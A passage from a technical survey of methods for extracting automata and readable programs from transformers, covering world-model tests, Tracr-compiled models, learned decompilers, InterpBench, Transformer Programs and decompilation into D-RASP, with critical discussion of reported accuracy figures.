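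Adriaensen and Maene kept the internal check and dropped the stand-in. They use the transformer's final vector, just before the output is computed, as its state. To find the next state after a symbol, they add the symbol to the string and run the transformer again to get the new vector. In their account, the transformer simulates a *generalised* transition function, which maps a whole string to a state, whereas an RNN maps a state and a symbol to the next state. They object that Zhang and colleagues' automaton is aligned with the intermediate RNN instead of the transformer, and that the RNN is redundant. This seems right, because the stand-in mainly makes it possible to continue from a vector, and rerunning the transformer on a longer string serves the same purpose.

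Their method extracts Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states can carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". They trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages, three networks per language, and recovered exactly the target machine from 19 of the 21, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The other two runs hit the 30-second limit and returned large machines. But these transformers learned to output the target machine's current state after every symbol. That avoids the problem with 1 and 11 described above, but also makes it less surprising that the method could find the states.

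Changing the training data gives better evidence that the machines describe the networks. For the language of strings containing only 1s, Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers on valid strings alone, so the training data never showed what should happen after a 0. These networks were wrong at each of the last ten positions of the test strings, and the extracted machines matched their outputs at all of them. Like the networks, the machines lacked the state that a 0 should lead to.

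Even a correct automaton of this kind describes only which strings end up in which region of the final vectors, not how the attention heads and MLPs put them there.

### Do transformers treat equivalent prefixes alike?

Extraction is likely to give a small automaton only if the transformer treats strings that lead to the same state in the same way. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in tasks whose correct automaton is known.

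Their compression test takes two prefixes that reach the same state and looks for a continuation that the model accepts after one but not after the other. In the main experiment, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each symbol a probability above 0.01. The true automaton has no such continuation, so a pair scores 1 if the model has none either and 0 otherwise. The distinction test takes prefixes that reach different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them in the model with those that separate them in the automaton. Precision is the share of the model's continuations that also separate the prefixes in the automaton, and recall is the share of the automaton's continuations that also separate them in the model.

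The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The map has 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths computed after randomly altering the street lengths, and on random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
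|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column barely tests whether the model tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues explain why with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

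If a transformer treats two equivalent prefixes differently, any automaton that matches it needs separate states for them. A faithful automaton for the taxi models would therefore be larger than the correct one and would not look like the street map. The random-walk model rarely confuses different states, but it splits many single states into several. The 30-state automata that Zhang and colleagues found may be a small example of the same splitting, although the stand-in makes it hard to be sure.

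A simple classifier correctly identified the current intersection from the transformers' last-layer vectors in 91% to 99% of cases. So a network's vectors can encode the correct state even when its predictions also depend on the path taken to that state. Finding an automaton's states inside a transformer is therefore not enough to show that the automaton describes the transformer's behaviour.

The compression test is strict, since one bad continuation is enough to fail a pair, but the failures seem to be more than occasional errors. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. The failures also mattered in practice. When the researchers replaced 10% of turns with the valid turn that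 the model ranked lowest, the share of routes the shortest-path model completed correctly fell from 99% to 6%, while the random-walk model still completed essentially all of them.

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on large language models, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

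### Automata from language models

An automaton extracted from a language model needs to produce probabilities. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, used probabilistic DFAs, in which each state has a probability for every next symbol. They applied the method to GPT-2, but restricted its output with a second automaton that runs alongside the model and blocks disallowed symbols.

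Carrasco and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to generating the digits of a number between 0 and 1, learned an automaton from it, and drew 10,000 numbers from the automaton and from GPT-2. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the distributions are the same. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the samples still matched across ten bins, but finer tests found clear differences. The approach can therefore describe a small, restricted part of a language model's behaviour, but it became less accurate when they allowed more tokens.

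*L\*LM* (2024) gives a language model a description of a task and then has it label strings for an automaton learner. The resulting DFA describes the model's interpretation of the task and isn't meant to describe the model's computation.

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the classical test for whether two strings lead to the same state from yes-or-no languages to language models, which assign probabilities. Its algorithm finds the corresponding automaton whenever the language model is regular, which is a demanding condition. When the model isn't regular, the automata keep growing, as they did for balanced brackets.

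## Compiled transformers and the recovery of their source programs

Zhang and colleagues could check how well an extracted automaton predicted a transformer's outputs, but not whether it matched the transformer's method, because nobody knew that method. Compiled models avoid this problem because their weights come from a known program instead of from training, so we can compare any description of the model with the program. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to produce such models from RASP programs, and other researchers have since tried to recover the program from the weights.

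### From program to weights

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' work is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "x a c x" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps.

First, it represents the program as a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting nodes, `frac_prevs` is the end node, and arrows lead from each operation to the ones that use its result.

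Second, Tracr lists the values that each node can take. `is_x` is always 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to four symbols `frac_prevs` must be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The list may include a few values that never occur, but it doesn't miss any. Tracr needs these lists because it stores most variables in a one-hot code, which has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. Numerical variables such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs` use only one dimension each.

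Third, it translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and a `select` together with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head. The MLP for `is_x` reads the code for the token and writes 1 if the token is "x". The head for `frac_prevs` needs two matrices. One sets the attention scores, which are 100 for every pair of positions that `prevs` selects and 0 for all others. The other copies the average of `is_x` into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

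There is one complication. A RASP `select` may choose no positions at all, but softmax weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts an extra token, BOS ("beginning of sequence"), in front of every input, and can give it a score of 50. BOS then receives almost all the weight if the program selects nothing else, and almost none otherwise. These are the values when the head updates the position of "c" in "x a c x":

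| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Weight after softmax | about 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about 0 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted average of the last row is 1/3, as required.

Fourth, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP. Since every layer of a transformer starts with attention, the model needs two layers, and the first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing. For larger programs, Tracr always finds a correct arrangement but sometimes not the smallest one.

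Fifth, it lays out the residual stream, giving each variable dimensions that no other variable uses anywhere in the network. This model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token code, the position code and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Finally, it writes out the weight matrices. It merges heads and MLPs that can run in parallel, and splits each head's two matrices into the query, key, value and output matrices of a standard transformer.

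An MLP that works on one-hot codes is a lookup table with an entry for each possible value, or for each pair of values if the operation has two inputs. For numerical inputs, the MLP divides the range into buckets and assigns an output to each. This lets a compiled model compute a step like `count % 2`, which a trained MLP would have to approximate. For strings of up to 20 symbols, the compiled MLP only needs to cover counts from 0 to 20. The compiled model covers fewer inputs than its source program, because it has no position codes or table entries beyond its maximum length. ALTA, a later compiler, encodes its MLPs as sparse sets of transition rules, so it doesn't need an entry for every combination of values.

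Tracr can't compile every RASP program as written. For example, RASP allows the programmer to combine two `select` tables with "or", which a single attention head generally cannot do. If we add the scores for the two conditions, a position might get 200 if both hold and 100 if only one does. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the positions with 200, although "or" should treat both kinds of position alike. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores solves the problem, except for very restricted conditions. The programmer has to add an MLP that first combines the variables into pairs, and pairing a variable that has m values with one that has n values requires m × n dimensions. With such changes, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described.

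### What a known program can test

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because we already know what the methods should find. Vafa and colleagues used a classifier to read a taxi's location from a transformer's vectors. If we trained the same kind of classifier to answer "is this symbol an x?" on the compiled model above, it would succeed before the first layer, because the token's code already contains the answer. But the attention head uses `is_x`, which the first MLP computes later, rather than that code. With a trained network, we might wrongly conclude from the classifier's success that we had found the variable the head reads, and we would have no source program to check that against.

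Conmy and colleagues have used Tracr models in this way to test a method that finds circuits automatically. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a method will work on trained networks, because it can succeed just because compiled weights are tidy. Lindner and colleagues call passing such a test a minimum bar. Failure is usually more informative, though they point out that a method might fail because it depends on features of real networks that compiled ones lack.

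### Training a network to invert the compiler

Anyone who knows Tracr's rules could write a decompiler by hand, but it would work only on Tracr's output. In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) used machine learning instead, expecting a learned decompiler to be easier to extend to trained networks. Baker's decompiler is a "meta-model", a neural network that takes another network's weights as input.

The training data came from random programs. Baker started each program with `tokens` and `indices`, repeatedly applied a random operation to variables already in the program, and deleted every step that did not affect the output. The programs had up to 15 operations, and compiling them gave about 900,000 pairs of programs and weights. The decompiler used the GPT-2 architecture with 774 million parameters. It took the weights as input in blocks of up to 512 numbers and output each line of the program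 as five tokens, one for the operation, three for its arguments and one for the name of the result.

The best version of the decompiler predicted 73.04% of the tokens correctly on programs it had not seen, but it got only 0.4% of the programs entirely right. The token accuracy is somewhat inflated, because operations with fewer than three arguments leave some slots blank, and these blanks are predictable once the decompiler has identified the operation. However, the scoring is harsh when the decompiler misses a line, because all the lines after it are then in the wrong place and count as errors.

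Some of the errors may also come from the compiler. The decompiler had the most trouble with elementwise operations, and in one typical example it predicted one where the source program had two in a row. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one before it builds the MLP, so the weights do not record them as separate steps, and a decompiler could at best guess that there were two.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) had much more success with a similar approach in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They trained their decompiler on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, paired with their compiled weights. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly and programs with more than two elementwise operations on pairs of variables, because the latter could take several minutes to compile. They based the decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition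 system. One half reads the weights, treating each weight matrix as a single token, and the other half writes the program one token at a time.

They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it was given the correct beginning of the program at each step and predicted the next token. In the other, it continued from its own earlier output.

| What the decompiler continues from | Identical to the source | Runs without error | Equivalent to the source |
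|---|---|---|---|
| The correct beginning | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| Its own output | 26% | 91% | 73% |

Thurnherr and Riesen report over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% equivalent programs in their summary, but these figures come from different tests. The second row is the relevant one for decompilation, since nobody has the correct beginning of an unknown program. The decompiler produces more working programs when it isn't given the correct beginning, possibly partly because the same program can often be written in several ways, for example by defining two independent variables in either order. A decompiler that continues from its own output can stay consistent with the version it has already started.

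In 47% of the cases, the decompiled program was behaviourally equivalent to the source program but not identical to it. Some of these differences are harmless. In one example, the only difference was that one program had abs(x) where the other had "x if x > 0 else 0". Since x was a count and could not be negative, both versions give the same lookup table and describe the network equally well.

Other equivalent programs may reach the same outputs by different steps. When Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on all 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were duplicates. Baker noticed that random programs often give the same output whatever the input. A decompiler could therefore match the behaviour of many such programs while getting their steps wrong, so the 73% is an upper bound on how often the decompiled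 program faithfully described the mechanism. A stricter test would be to compile the decompiled program again and compare its weights with the original ones.

It's hard to say why these results are so much better than Baker's. Baker's decompiler predicted the whole program at once, and Baker suggested that generating it token by token would help. But Thurnherr and Riesen also used shorter programs and filtered out more of the difficult ones. Their decompiler is still far from practical. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, and Thurnherr and Riesen say a person may need minutes to work out what even one of these short programs does.

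Langosco, who supervised Baker's thesis, has worked on the same problem with other colleagues. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they used meta-models to generate RASP code from compiled models and to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviours) in image models.

### Do the results carry over to trained weights?

A decompiler that works on compiled models may fail on trained ones because compiled and trained weights look so different. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, it has no layer normalisation, and each of its variables has its own dimensions. Trained networks seem to represent more variables than they have dimensions, so several variables share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. RASP also limits what the source program can do, because its attention patterns are all-or-nothing and it outputs definite values, whereas a language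 model outputs probabilities. Lindner and colleagues note that parts of real language models often just make some tokens more or less likely, which RASP cannot express.

The order of the weights is another obstacle. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, does not change what the network does. An MLP with 100 hidden units has about 10^158 equivalent orderings. A compiler arranges its units systematically, but training could produce any of these orderings. A decompiler would have to recognise them all as the same program.

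Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by forcing the variables to share dimensions. They placed a matrix W between the residual stream and every part of the network, so that each part reads from and writes to a stream with fewer dimensions. They trained only W and left the other weights as Tracr had produced them. The training penalised differences from the original model in the final output and in the output of each layer.

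Lindner and colleagues could compress the model that computes the fraction of "x" symbols from 14 dimensions to 6 without making it perform worse. Because they knew the original variables, they could see what had happened to each one. In a version with eight dimensions, the codes for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the program only checks whether a symbol is "x". `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, while the position codes overlapped. `is_x` also partly overlapped with the code for "x", which contains the same information.

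Compression had a more worrying effect on a program that sorts distinct numbers. The program finds each number's position in the sorted sequence by counting how many of the others are smaller. In "3 1 2", two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 goes to position 2, counting from 0. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original model stores each target position in a one-hot code, while the compressed model appeared to use a single number.

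The compressed model may still carry out the same sorting algorithm but encode one variable differently. The labels Tracr attached to the original model were no longer accurate, however, even though training had changed only one matrix. After a compiled network has been trained, we have to check that it still works as its source program describes.

To create a harder test for decompilers, Baker used compression to halve the width of the residual stream. Baker also trained what the thesis calls natural models. Their weights all start at random, and training adjusts them until each part of the network reproduces the output of the corresponding part of a compiled model.

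| Networks to decompile | Networks in the dataset | Tokens correct | Programs at least 50% correct | Programs at least 70% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.04% | 95.4% | 58.41% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 87% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.18% | 88.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Baker considered 60.18% an impressive result for networks with trained weights. I would be more cautious

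 about this figure, because the share of programs that are at least half correct barely depends on the kind of network, while the share that are at least 70% correct falls from 58.41% to 8.4%. This pattern suggests that about half of the tokens are easy to guess from what random programs usually look like. Baker gives no score for a decompiler that never sees the weights, so we can't tell how much of the 60.18% comes from reading them.

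The decline from compiled to natural models is also hard to interpret. Training a network for each program takes a lot of compute, so Baker had far fewer examples of the harder kinds of model, and the decompilers tended to memorise them. More data might have raised the scores. However, the natural models are probably easier to decompile than ordinary trained networks, because each part of a natural model was trained to imitate part of a compiled one, whereas ordinary training specifies only the final output.

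### Training realistic weights around a known program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) also trained new networks to follow known programs, but they used interventions to enforce this. They considered compression inadequate because it leaves the network's structure unchanged, and any component that was entirely zero stays zero.

Their method pairs each attention head and MLP of a compiled model with one in the same layer of a new network. The new network usually has some heads left unpaired. Suppose the compiled model is the one that computes the fraction of "x" symbols. On "x a c x", its last output is 1/2. If we replace the output of its first MLP with that MLP's output on "x x x x", every symbol counts as an "x" and the last output becomes 1. Training requires the new network's last output to change in the same way when we make the same replacement in the paired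 MLP.

This requirement alone does not stop the unpaired components from contributing to the network's answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also required the answer to remain correct when they replaced an unpaired component's output with its output on some other input. They trained their 16 main models until the models met both requirements in every validation test. In networks trained without the second requirement, some unpaired components had a large effect on the output.

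The resulting benchmark contains 86 networks. One identifies the indirect object of a sentence, using a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. The other 85 follow RASP programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench, a set of programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with GPT-4. The networks' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than those of compiled models. Automated circuit discovery also works on them more as it does on ordinary networks than as it does on compiled ones.

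The match with the source program may not hold for all inputs, because the unpaired components have no effect on the kinds of inputs used in training but may affect the output on others. The method also pairs whole components, so it tests what a head or MLP contributes but not how it computes it. Because Gupta and colleagues chose the algorithm in advance, their networks are not evidence of which algorithms ordinary training would produce.

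Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly in its basic form, but a version with more careful gradient estimates did nearly as well as ACDC. Because these methods recover circuits, the comparison doesn't measure how well a decompiler would recover the programs.

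Researchers still use compiled models for this kind of work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers and lists TracrBench, which has 121 programs, among the available benchmarks. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still considered it an open question whether trained transformers implement simple programs at all. They approached the question by translating the weights directly instead of training a decompiler on compiled examples.

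## Transformers trained so that they can be read as programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted training so that every network it can produce translates into Python. They call these networks Transformer Programs. A decompiler, by contrast, has to work with whatever weights training produces.

### The constraints

In an ordinary transformer, all the parts add to the same residual stream, so it is hard to tell what each part contributed. The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables, each with its own dimensions, much like that of a compiled model. Each module appends its output as a new variable and leaves the earlier ones intact. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of k values.

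An attention head reads three variables, which serve as its query, key and value. A table pairs every query value with exactly one key value. At each position, the head finds the positions whose key matches and copies the value variable from the nearest one, or from the token that marks the start of the sequence if there is no match. Other heads count by adding up a number over all matching positions. An MLP reads two variables and outputs a third, so a table listing the output for every possible input pair describes it fully. Finally, a linear classifier scores each possible answer by summing learned weights for the variables, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

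Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a network can't switch gradually from reading one variable to reading another. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a score for each option and let the network use a weighted mixture of options during training. To get the weights, they add random noise to the scores, divide by a number called the temperature, and apply softmax. Training starts at a temperature of 3, where two options with scores of 2 and 1 would get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 without the noise. The temperature falls to 0.01 by the end of training, where the first option would get practically all the weight. Friedman and colleagues then keep only the most probable option for each choice, and a fixed procedure converts the result into code.

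### One program from weights to Python

In the simplest example, the input alternates between letters and digits and ends with a letter. The network should output the digit that followed that last letter earlier in the input, so the answer for "a 1 b 2 b 2 a" is 1. The network has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it accepts up to ten tokens, including the start token.

Training made the first head use positions as both query and key, and tokens as the value. Its rule is a table of 0s and 1s with a single 1 in each row. Row 2 has its 1 in column 1, row 4 has its 1 in column 3, and so on. Each row becomes a line of the program:

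```
if q_position in {2}:
    return k_position == 1
if q_position in {4}:
    return k_position == 3
```

This head copies the previous token. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. The row for "a" has its 1 in the column for "a", which gives

```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

and likewise for the other letters. On the example, the first head writes the following:

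| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The token at position 7 is "a". The first head wrote "a" at position 2, so the second head copies the token at position 2, which is 1. If the last letter is new, nothing matches and the second head copies the start token, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". The program made no mistakes on the test set.

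The code includes accidents of training. At position 9, the first head copies the start token instead of the previous token. This does no harm, because position 9 is the last and no later position reads what the head writes there. The code also lists positions one at a time, so it has no rule for an eleventh token. But a person writing RASP would cover every length with one condition, that the key position is one less than the query position.

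Each function in the code corresponds to one module, so overwriting a variable in the program has the same effect as overwriting it in the network. This construction guarantees mechanistic faithfulness, which has to be tested by experiment for other descriptions.

### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. This can be misleading, because one wrong token makes the whole output wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 240 new networks per task at a similar scale and also measured how often the whole output was correct. The last column gives the results of their best network for each task.

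| Task | Tokens correct (2023) | Lines of code after pruning (2023) | Whole outputs correct (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 160 | 100% |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 | 97.45% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 713 | 99.79% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 666 | 16.45% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 892 | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 733 | 95.75% |

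The difference was even larger for summing numbers of one or two digits, a task that later researchers added. The best network got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers.

The programs are far longer than anything a person would write for these tasks. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it was a collection of heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when the network is filling an early position and to a 4 when it is filling a later one. If the input contains a 1, the head raises the score for putting a 1 in the first or second position. Together, many such heuristics get more than 99% of the output tokens right, but no part of the program is recognisable as a sorting algorithm.

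Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, except those based on counting. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum input length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, performance dropped for both kinds of network, but much more for the Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, the gap was over 50 percentage points.

Transformer Programs seem to do better on text. They beat a small ordinary transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, and scored within about three points of such a transformer on four classification tasks. However, on three of those four tasks, a model that ignores word order scored within about a point of the Transformer Program, so these tasks require little of the kind of computation we would want a program to explain.

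### Why training falls short

Friedman and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is training, since one can write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks. They tested this on reversing strings of up to 16 symbols, which needs only two layers with one head each. Starting from random weights, three training runs reached about 24% accuracy. When the researchers set the attention rules and input variables by hand and trained the rest, the runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. But when the input variables of either attention layer had to be learned, accuracy was between 14% and 44%.

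Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve both the training and the modules. They gradually replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also let heads blend the one-to-one rule with graded scores, and added information about position to the numerical variables. In their tests, accuracy at ranking by frequency rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and program length fell from 1,334 lines to 894. Accuracy at counting equally frequent symbols rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, still below the 98.40% that Friedman and colleagues had already reported. Larger inputs remained a problem, with accuracy at reversing falling from 99.99% to 59.35% when both length and vocabulary doubled.

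Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the gain. Their version of these changes averaged 64.98% on ranking by frequency, against 81.78% for the original method. This suggests that the improvement is fragile, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two groups used different settings.

Replacing mixtures of options with definite choices also introduces error. Partway through training, while it was still mixing options, one of Lee and colleagues' addition networks got 90.50% of sums right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right. Completing the training raised the program's score to only 56.12%. The guarantee of exactness therefore covers only the network after all its choices have become definite, and that network may be much less accurate than the earlier one that mixed options.

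### Separating movement from arithmetic

The only numbers in the original Transformer Programs are whole-number counts. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) wanted to extract formulas as well. (This is a different group from the one that trained recurrent stand-ins.) The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a list of ordinary numbers. Each attention head only moves information, by choosing one position and copying one number from it unchanged. Computation is left to the MLPs, each of which consists of several small networks that take two numbers from the same position and output one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stream.

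Training again starts with mixtures of options and lowers the temperature, this time from 10 to 0.1, with the shift from softmax to sparsemax that Lai-Dang and colleagues introduced. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's error during training with the error it would have if each mixture were immediately replaced by a single option. The error during training fell early, and the gap between the two errors closed later. The network apparently learns what to compute while it is still mixing options, and settles on a structure afterwards.

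To translate the modules into code, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small network, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. They then start at the output and substitute these rules and formulas until only the original inputs are left.

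In one task, the network has to say whether the current bit x and the previous bit p differ. The extracted program comes down to

```
m      = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * p
```

This expands to x + p − 2xp, apart from rounding. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The formula for m summarizes what the small network does, but it is not a translation of the network's weights. The network takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function. It never multiplies its two inputs, although the product fits all four possible pairs of bits. The Discrete Transformer therefore trades the guarantee of exactness that Transformer Programs have for much shorter code. The programs for its smaller networks have about 20 to 50 lines. Programs for larger networks have up to 124 lines, partly because several heads had learned to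 copy the same number, but a penalty on the output weights cut one program from 96 lines to 34.

### Comparison with programs from recurrent networks

Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of MIPS, the system that extracts Python programs from RNNs. On 24 tasks with discrete values, MIPS found a perfect program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer for 20. Both failed on the same three, and the Discrete Transformer scored 99% on binary addition. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules are hard to write with standard arithmetic operators. The Discrete Transformer handled five more tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, with typical errors below 0.01. MIPS cannot handle these because it converts the network's states into bits or integers.

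The two kinds of program keep track of a running total in very different ways. An RNN stores the total in its state. The Discrete Transformer writes out each total and then reads it back as part of its input, and its program is simply

```
output = last total + number nine positions back
```

The input always has ten numbers and the totals follow it, so the next number to add is nine positions behind the latest total. With an input of any other length, the program would add the wrong numbers. The addition program that MIPS extracted from an RNN works for numbers of any length.

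### What the programs describe

The program learned by a constrained network depends on the constraints as well as on the task, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer would have learned from the same data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic in an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, it instead learned to use a head that attends to the larger number. They present this as an advantage, because a researcher can steer the network towards a preferred kind of algorithm.

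Friedman and colleagues reply that they are designing a more interpretable transformer, not extracting rules from an existing one. This is a fair answer if the new network can replace the old one, so the loss of accuracy on larger inputs is the more serious objection. Zhang and colleagues also say they deliberately give up expressive power for interpretability. Because each attention head in their model copies a single number, combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input grows.

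The other objection is that an exact program can be too long to understand. Friedman and colleagues accept that their programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive", and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of simple functions and inspecting each function separately with a debugger. Lai-Dang and colleagues also see a need for ways to simplify or summarise the code.

Inspecting one function at a time worked well for a program that counts symbols. The program had a perfect test score, but an automatic checker found that it answered 6 when given seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and saw that it counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example included that label. They retrained five networks with more examples of large counts, and each was correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

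It worked less well for ranking by frequency. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the program should output 4 3 1, but it put 4 in second place as well. Lee and colleagues traced the error to how the classifier weighted one correct count, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. Without that count, 3 would have beaten 4 for second place by 15.894 to 15.797. A program from a larger network, trained on more data with more ties, put 1 in second place instead, again because of how the classifier weighted a correct count. Both programs have over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. Lee and colleagues explained these mistakes but did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program.

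## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers into RASP

Friedman and colleagues restricted training so that they could read the resulting networks as programs. Huang and colleagues extract programs from ordinarily trained transformers. Their method rewrites a network's weights as an equivalent, usually enormous, program in D-RASP, then removes the parts that don't affect the network's predictions.

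Researchers tested the decompilation method on small GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers, each trained on a single task such as sorting. An existing theory predicted which of these networks would contain a short program.

### The length generalization conjecture

Transformers trained on short inputs sometimes also work on much longer ones, and whether they do depends heavily on the task. To explain this, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed the RASP length generalization conjecture, which is that a transformer tends to length-generalize on a task if a single short RASP program solves it at every length.

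The program must be written in RASP-L, a subset of RASP without loops or branching. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols among the tasks that fit the conjecture. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* also used the conjecture to improve training, and achieved the first strong length generalization on parity and addition in transformers trained from scratch.

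*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned the idea into a theorem about C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count the positions meeting some condition and compare weighted sums of the counts. The theorem guarantees length generalization on any task that has a C-RASP program, and it allows the programs to use certain operations on positions as well. Later work, such as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), has used the theorem to predict which versions of a copying task a transformer will handle at new lengths.

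The guarantee assumes idealised training, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converges to a single algorithm. Real training stops much earlier. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but notes that it also predicts success on a family of parity languages. This prediction could still be consistent with experience if transformers need an astronomically large number of examples to learn those languages.

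The theory also leaves open whether a network that length-generalizes runs the short program or does something more complicated that gives the same answers. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expected large transformers to start out mixing many computations chaotically, so it did not expect a short RASP program to make a task easy to learn. To find out which programs trained networks run, we have to extract them.

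### Translating a network exactly

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot codes for the symbol and the position, as in Tracr's models. It creates more variables with RASP's operations, but `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of true or false, and `aggregate` takes an average weighted by the softmax of those scores. An MLP becomes an `element_wise_op`, and `project` converts variables into scores for the possible next symbols.

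Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. To make an exact translation possible, Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can take the place of this division:

```
(x − mean(x)) / std(x) · γ + β   →   (x − mean(x)) · γ′ + β
```

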